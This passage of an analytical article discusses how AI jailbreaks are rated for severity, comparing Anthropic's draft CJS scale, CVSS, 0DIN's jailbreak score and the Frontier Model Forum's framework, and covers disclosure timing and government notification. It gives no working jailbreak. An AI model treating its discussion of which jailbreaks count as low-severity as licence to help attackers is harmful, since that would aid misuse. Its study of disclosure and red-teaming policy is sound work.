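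Any academics who had tested Fable 5 during its first three days on sale also lost the version they had measured.

### How the draft severity scale works

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company whose researchers set off the episode helped write the standard for judging later ones. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

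A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for help at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. If many of the model's answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones, the score falls.
2. Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
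3. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill in using chatbots it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The grader adds up the four scores and looks up the level. But if capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0 no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. Based on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon technique would be rated CJS-0 for this reason.

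Graders may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it because the model produced one exceptionally dangerous answer, such as a new critical flaw in very common software, even if the technique is narrow and unreliable. They might also raise it because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another open finding, or because nobody can block it soon. Being hard to fix can therefore make a jailbreak count as more serious, whereas companies have cited that difficulty as a reason to exclude jailbreaks from bug bounties.

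Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software that came to light in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something extremely valuable, so its capability gain and level would have been high. If somebody got a jailbroken model to find the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero because every security scanner already detects it. Scoring would stop there, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

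The scale sensibly measures how much a jailbreak adds to existing danger, but this makes one company's rating depend on its competitors. If a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model are rated less severe, because attackers can get similar help elsewhere. Anthropic's draft includes "comparable publicly deployed resources" in the baseline but does not specify whether these include models that are themselves easy to jailbreak. Grok 4.5 was very easy to jailbreak, so including it could lower many ratings.

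### Publishing can raise the rating

The discoverability axis creates a problem for academics because a technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. A university team could report a jailbreak in March, have Anthropic grade it, and then raise that grade by a level when it publishes the paper in June, although neither the technique nor the model has changed.

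This is a fair description of risk. Schneier's graph of a software flaw's danger over time also rises as more people learn about the flaw. But a company could use the higher rating to argue that the researchers caused the severity. Before publication, a company that gets finders to sign secrecy agreements keeps the score at zero, so the jailbreak looks less urgent and the company's engineers may put off the repair. If they do, the finder has more reason to publish.

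The rule also depends on who counts as "trusted", which the company receiving the report would presumably decide. A stranger with a university address might not qualify. The draft is also unclear about simple tricks. It gives the full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps quiet about, so an easy trick that a trusted professor keeps quiet about fits both rules. The full score makes more sense, because others will soon find the trick anyway.

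Publishing two ratings would be better, one for what the jailbreak lets someone do and another for how likely attackers are to get it. Only the second would then change when a paper came out.

### Comparison with software scores

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compared the proposal to CVSS, the standard score for software flaws, and took it as a sign that AI companies had reached a conclusion that security teams reached years ago. The two scales are similar mostly in form, since both combine several factors into named bands. CVSS grades a flaw by the damage it allows, so Log4Shell keeps its 2021 score of 10, the maximum, although every scanner now finds it. The jailbreak scale grades how much an attacker gains, so a jailbreak's rating falls as tools improve.

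Publication also matters less in CVSS than in Anthropic's draft, where it changes one of the four main inputs. The CVSS base score doesn't depend on whether attackers know about a flaw. An optional adjustment in version 3.1 multiplies the base score by 0.91 if nobody has demonstrated an attack, and by 1 if working attack code is widely available. The image-library flaw, with a base score of 8.8, would score 8.1 in the first case and 8.8 in the second, and both count as "high".

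The security vendor 0DIN already had a score for jailbreaks, and Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, described how the company uses it to sort and disclose reports. As set out in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the formula is

$$\text{score} = 10\,(0.25\,V + 0.15\,M + 0.30\,R + 0.30\,F),$$

where $V$ is the share of AI vendors affected, $M$ the share of models, $R$ the share of subjects the trick can be adapted to, and $F$ how much forbidden content the answers contain. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has an average $F$ of 80%, which gives 6.95.

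The formula doesn't account for whether the forbidden content was available elsewhere. A jailbreak that got every model to recite well-known facts about illegal drugs could score 10. One that worked perfectly on all subjects, but only on the single most capable model, would score 6.65 with the same five vendors and ten models. Anthropic's scale would probably rate the second jailbreak as more serious.

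| | CVSS 3.1 base score | Anthropic's draft | 0DIN's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | A flaw in software | A technique for getting cyberattack help | A technique for getting forbidden content |
| Range | 0 to 10 | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | 0 to 10 |
| Other tools can already do the same | No effect | Drops to the lowest level | No effect |
| Somebody publishes the technique | No effect | Can raise the level | No direct effect |
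| Works on several companies' products | No effect | No separate axis | Raises the score |

The last row is a gap in Anthropic's draft that matters to a university team whose attack transfers between chatbots. An attack that works on four companies' models needs four repairs, and people should take that into account when deciding how long an embargo lasts.

### Companies grading their own failures

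The obvious objection is that Anthropic wrote a scale that would give a zero to the incident that had embarrassed it. The first axis, which can end the scoring by itself, depends on almost the same question that Anthropic had used to defend itself a few days earlier. Techzine saw the proposal as an attempt to set the rules for the whole industry.

Anyone who cares about harm should still ask what a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have. Anthropic could have been right about Amazon's report even if it was also acting in its own interest. Under Anthropic's draft, outsiders who have the technique can also check and dispute the score by running the same request on weaker models.

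The rule that levels can only go up offers less protection than it seems to. It stops a company from lowering a rating after the calculation, but the important judgements come earlier, when somebody chooses the comparison models and decides whether the model's help was expert-level. A company that scores capability gain at zero gets CJS-0 without breaking the rule. Outsiders can't check any of this if the technique is secret, and a technique has to be secret to get a low discoverability score.

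The events of June did not show that governments are better at judging how serious a jailbreak is. By Anthropic's account, the officials acted on verbal evidence and imposed a restriction that stopped all use of the model over a technique that gave attackers nothing new. The CAISI review was not a fully independent verdict either, because the public learned about it from Anthropic.

FAR.AI's July comparison, which Anthropic did not run, is better evidence that Fable 5 was hard to jailbreak broadly. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI complained that companies had until then described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. But the comparison doesn't show whether Amazon's narrow technique was serious. Judging that would require an outside body with access to the technique, which is why the clearing-house proposal includes independent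 grading.

### The Forum's version

In November the Frontier Model Forum released its own draft, version 1.0 of the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Its four components closely match Anthropic's, and each gets a score from zero to three. Tom's Hardware called the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped write the new one.

The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood. That is close to the separation academics need, but the framework then combines the scores from both groups into one rating from low to critical. When a jailbreak goes from very hard to find to something anyone can look up, its score rises by three of a possible twelve points. Capability gain limits how far the other scores can move the rating, so publication should matter less for a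 jailbreak that gives attackers little new capability.

The definitions are more concrete than in the July draft. A three for capability gain means that the jailbroken model performs like one with no safeguards, and a three for scope means that the technique works unchanged on at least two unrelated kinds of attack. The Forum stresses that companies should still deal with findings that score zero, using their ordinary policies and security ratings. A jailbreak that helps somebody flood a website with traffic would score low because attackers can already buy that service.

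Microsoft, another member, has suggested a different test. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the company thinks an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not on the jailbreak technique alone. That works well for a company investigating a break-in, but it would rate almost every academic jailbreak as not serious at all, because a careful researcher stops before there are any consequences.

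The Forum advised against relying on the framework until the comment period ended in December, so it was not yet meant for settling disputes. There is still no agreed public scale for the severity of chemical or biological jailbreaks, where an underestimate could do the most damage.

### Governments as readers of jailbreak reports

After the suspension, Anthropic promised to notify the appropriate government officials whenever it identifies significant jailbreaks, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. It also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable new models, and to take part in a clearing house for software vulnerabilities that an executive order of 2 June set up across several federal agencies. Only Anthropic made these commitments, but Techzine reported that OpenAI, apparently alarmed by the episode, held back the general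 release of GPT-5.6 and released it in stages.

A researcher who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic should therefore assume that American officials may hear of it, whatever country she works in and whether or not she wants them to. This can help, because officials can press a company that ignores reports and warn the operators of power stations and banks.

Officials risk reacting to the word "jailbreak" before anyone has established what the technique can do. University laboratories are especially vulnerable to orders like the one issued on 12 June, because many doctoral students are foreign nationals. Even if Anthropic had been able to check passports and suspend only the people the order named, a foreign doctoral student in California would have lost access to the model while her American supervisor kept it.
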